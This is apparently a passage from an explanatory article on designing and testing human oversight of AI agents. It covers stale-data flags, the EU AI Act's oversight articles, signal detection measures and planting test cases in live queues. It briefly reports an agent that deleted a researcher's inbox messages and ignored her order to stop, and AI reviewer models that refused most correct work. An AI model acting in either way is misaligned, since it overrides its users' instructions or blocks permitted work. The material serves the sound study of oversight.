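The last row shows that as a clinic improves its records and stale data become rarer, a larger share of flags are wrong, which gives overseers more reason to ignore them. The clinic should then raise the age limit or require an additional sign of change.

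### Refreshing data before asking

There is little reason to make the overseer click a button for a check that software can do. The agent's software could refresh the data behind the eight or nine requests flagged each hour before the overseer sees them. In about three cases, the data would have changed and the agent would have to revise or drop the request. The overseer would see a flag only when a refresh failed, or about once every 70 minutes if one refresh in ten failed.

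The agent shouldn't decide when to refresh data. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models' decisions with people's on whether an agent should look something up again after some time had passed. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, no model scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Some models relied on old results, and others rechecked facts that hardly change. Newer models may do better, but ordinary software can apply a fixed cut-off without this judgement.

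The software should hold the approval request until the data refresh has finished, whatever the agent does, because telling the agent to wait isn't reliable. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

Refreshing the data first also helps the agent. In Hu and Ramachandran's experiments, showing dates and sources helped all four models, but only the larger two recovered most of their accuracy. When the researchers resolved the conflict between old and new values before the models read the data, all four were almost always right.

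The data can change again while the request waits. Suppose the status of a payment changes every two hours on average, and a refund request waits 40 minutes for approval. The chance that the status has changed in the meantime is

1 − exp(−40/120) = 28%

The software should check the important value again just before it carries out the action, and cancel the approval if the value has changed. Otherwise it could, for example, issue a refund for a payment that no longer exists.

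A refresh finds only changes in records that the software can search. Some refreshes cost money, expose private data or disturb a patient, so a clinic wouldn't want to run them automatically for every request. The rare flags that remain could also be easy to miss, as the single dangerous command was in Anthropic's test. For actions that are hard to undo, it is safer to disable the approve button after a failed refresh until someone has dealt with it.

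### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, monitor it for anomalies, stop the system and reverse what it has done. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it.

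The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't mention the age of data. A provider could argue that automatic review with a stop button is enough for a low-risk step. But an overseer who has a minute for each request and can't see where the data came from is unlikely to know when to use their power to override the agent. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time to check a flagged request would be a sensible part of that support.

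These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and prioritising emergency patients. AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, also counts as high-risk. An agent that corrects delivery addresses for a shop would normally not be covered, but one that changes prescriptions could be if its software qualifies as a medical device.

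The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

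## Testing whether the display changes decisions

A clinic that adds a date to its approval screen needs to test whether the date helps. In the test, operators work through realistic cases at normal speed, some with the date and some without, and the testers plant stale data in a few of the cases. The date helps if operators catch more of the cases with stale data when it is shown, without refusing many more of the cases whose data are still correct.

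Auditors may accept weaker evidence than an experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of compliance with Article 14 to range from checklists to experiments. An auditor using a checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Both could be true of an overseer who still approves every stale request. An experiment would reveal that, but specialists would have to run it, and it is unclear how often companies would have to repeat it as systems and staff change.

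### What people say and what they click

In the eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians rated the explanation based on similar past cases 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, far below the other three. Yet they looked at it more, relative to its size on the screen, than at any of the others. A designer who relied on the ratings would have removed it first. The ratings were a poor guide to what physicians used, although the gaze data don't show that the explanation helped anyone.

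Users can also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Reported trust is even harder to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

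A click shows that someone opened a source, not that they read it or changed their decision. A date printed on the screen produces no clicks, and a label that works can reduce them, since a doctor who sees "Checked with the patient this morning" has less reason to open the note behind it.

### Building the test

The testers can take past requests from the clinic's records, remove the patients' identities and alter some of the data. Some requests would use a stale drug list, and others a poor source, such as an agent's note that doesn't give the origin of the dose. The altered requests should otherwise look like the sound ones, or operators may spot them by their wording.

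Some of the old data in the test should be correct. If all of it is wrong, an operator can get a perfect score by rejecting everything old, and the label will seem more useful than it would be in real work. In the earlier example, about 39% of 30-day-old drug lists were stale, so most lists of that age in the test should be correct.

Checking should also take as long in the test as it does at work. If the pharmacy record opens instantly and no other requests are waiting, operators may check everything. Testers can run the same cases at several speeds, as in the laboratory studies of time limits.

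The best design randomly assigns each operator to one of the two screens. Testing everyone on both screens requires fewer people, because each person is compared with themselves, but operators who see the label first may keep thinking about dates after it is removed.

The test needs to measure the share of stale cases caught, the share of sound cases refused, and the time per decision. Operators should also give a reason for each refusal, because someone who refuses a stale order only because the dose looks high has not noticed the stale data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to AI models that reviewed other models' work, and found that 98% of the reviewing models' catches named the real fault.

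### Better judgement or more caution

Suppose operators catch 60% of stale cases without the label and 80% with it, but the share of sound cases they refuse also rises, from 10% to 30%. The label seems to have helped with stale cases and done harm with sound ones, so the testers need a way to consider both changes together.

Signal detection theory provides one. It assumes that every case gives the operator some degree of suspicion, that stale cases give more on average, and that she refuses a case when her suspicion passes a threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages for stale and sound cases, in standard deviations:

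d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of stale cases caught and F the share of sound cases refused. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. An operator who refuses stale and sound cases equally often has a d′ of 0. If an operator lowers her threshold for refusing, she catches more stale cases and refuses more sound ones, but her d′ stays the same.

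| Screen | Stale cases caught | Sound cases refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 10% | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 |
| Label | 80% | 30% | 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37 |
| A label that improves judgement | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 |

The label in the second row made operators more cautious but no better at telling stale cases from sound ones. Without a label, operators with a d′ of 1.53 could have caught 84% of stale cases by lowering their threshold for refusing a case until they refused 30% of sound ones. Asking them to be more suspicious might have worked just as well.

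More caution can still be worthwhile if missed cases do enough harm. Suppose that 5 of every 100 requests are stale and, as before, that a check takes 5 minutes and a missed stale case wastes 50. With the label, operators catch one more stale case per 100 requests and refuse 19 more sound ones. The 20 extra checks take 100 minutes and save 50, so this label would save time overall only if a missed case wasted more than 100 minutes.

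The best threshold can be calculated as well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula that, in this example, becomes

β = (sound cases / stale cases) × (cost of a needless check / saving from a catch)

This comes to 95/5 × 5/45, or 2.1. Operators should therefore refuse a case only when what they see is at least 2.1 times as likely with stale data as with sound data. The threshold they use is exp((z(F)² − z(H)²) / 2). Without the label it is 2.2, which is close to the best threshold, but the label lowers it to 0.8.

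In experiments, some displays have improved people's judgement of AI advice, while others seem only to have made people more cautious. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered hard questions with AI help. Showing sources made them rely more on the AI's correct answers and less on its wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more good advice.

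Chen and Zheng's group had AI models check restaurant recommendations. The models caught nearly every planted error, however much detail they saw about how the work was done. But as the detail increased, the most affected model went from refusing 58% of correct recommendations to refusing 96%. Labelling each review with its restaurant sharply reduced these false refusals. People may respond differently, but a test that counted only caught errors would miss false refusals by either people or models.

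### How many judgements a test needs

Small tests can easily miss a useful effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the share of stale cases caught from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95, judgements of stale cases with the label and another 95 without it. The test also needs judgements of sound cases, which are not included in these numbers. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 385 judgements of stale cases per condition.

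The formula assumes that judgements are independent, as if 95 people each judged one stale case. Several judgements by the same person add less information, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each person judges m cases and the correlation between one person's judgements is r, the required total rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. The table uses an illustrative r of 0.1.

| People per condition | Stale cases each | Total judgements |
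|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 95 |
| 38 | 3 | 114 |
| 19 | 9 | 171 |
| 10 | 171 | 1,710 |
| 9 or fewer | No number is enough | – |

The testers can cut the number of people from 38 to 19, but they can't halve it again. They also need many different cases, because testing 95 people on the same stale list would show only how well the label works on that list.

Showing that a label helps operators tell stale cases from sound ones takes more data than showing that it helps them catch more stale ones. With 95 judgements of stale cases and 95 of sound cases per condition, the difference in d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.6. The drop from 1.53 to 1.37 in the example could therefore be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from the good label in the last row of the earlier table, the test would need about 215 independent judgements of each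 kind per condition.

Researchers can also calculate d′ for one person, but anyone who catches all five of their stale cases gets an infinite score. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of cases, which turns 5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

### What a short test misses

#### Rare stale cases

A test with many stale cases is quick to run, but people are better at finding things that appear often. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

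The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but the radiologists had, if anything, more reason to be careful during normal screening, when they thought all the mammograms came from real patients awaiting results.

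*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, with no reliable change in d′. The smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high. A clinic can therefore use a short test to compare two screens' d′, but should expect operators to catch a smaller share of stale cases at work, where such cases are rarer than in the test.

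The shift was also larger in studies that told people after every case whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Testers should therefore give this feedback only at the end of the session.

#### Weeks of use

A new label attracts attention partly because it is new. The testers should report results for each week separately, because if operators catch 80% of stale cases in the first week and 60% by the eighth, an average of 70% would hide the decline. They can also introduce the label in different departments on different dates. If the catch rate falls eight weeks after each department's start date, habituation is a likely cause, but a fall in every department in the same week suggests another cause, such as a staff shortage. A drop during a shift that disappears the next morning is probably due to tiredness.

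#### Deadlines and superiors

In a test, refusing a request doesn't keep a patient waiting or annoy a senior colleague. Even in the realistic simulation by Nagendran et al., physicians could not observe a patient over time or talk to several colleagues.

Testers can add some of this pressure. In half the sessions, an actor playing a senior doctor could call to ask why an order is late, and the testers could compare d′ and refusals with and without the call. None of the experiments described here did this. Such a test would be especially useful for military systems, given the reported pressure on commanders before the Minab strike.

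### Planting cases in live work

Airports have long tested screeners during their real work. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots the added image and gives frequent feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

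This score counts catches but not false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would get 100%, and one who only became more suspicious would appear more skilled. A clinic that copies the method should plant sound cases as well as stale ones so that it can measure false alarms and calculate d′.

The planted images must also look real. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% had either visible faults (such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe) or an unlikely scene (such as a gun lying on top of a small purse). Screeners who learn to recognise such images can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Similarly, a planted drug list with an odd patient name would test whether doctors notice odd names.

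The system also needs maintenance. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US government's audit office, officials replace images that are too easy and review those that screeners often miss. But the system was off for a long period on some new X-ray machines because of software problems, and nearly 14% of airports reported no results in fiscal year 2013. The agency in charge of screening had no process for identifying airports that had not reported.

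#### Planting few enough, safely

Planting too many cases changes the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had volunteers search for letters or fuzzy ovals in noisy images. In one condition, planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People in this condition generally found more targets than a two-reader system with no planted targets, but they also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity (d′). In the first experiment, they took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in the two-reader system.

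Evans and colleagues planted cases so slowly that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. An overseer with 60 requests an hour sees 480 in an eight-hour shift, so one planted stale request and one planted sound request per shift would hardly be noticeable. With 19 overseers on each screen, the clinic would reach the table's 171 judgements per condition after nine shifts. The test would need to run for a couple of months to measure habituation.

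The greatest danger is that a planted case has real effects. The planted mammograms had fictitious names and numbers, and the researchers blocked them from official interpretation. They told a radiologist that a case was planted only if she tried to enter a final abnormal report. The clinic's software should likewise cancel every planted order, whatever the overseer decides, and keep the false data where no other doctor or AI agent can copy it. Planted cases also take time away from real patients, so the software should stop adding them when the queue is long, and simulations have to test the busiest hours instead.

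Staff should know that the clinic plants cases, but not when. The radiologists had all agreed to take part. If managers use the scores to punish people, overseers can protect themselves by refusing more requests. This makes the catch rate look better, but sound requests pile up.

For AI agents, the tester also has to decide where to plant the stale case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Planting the case in the human review queue would test only those reviewers. Planting it in the agent's data would also show whether the software passes it on to a person.
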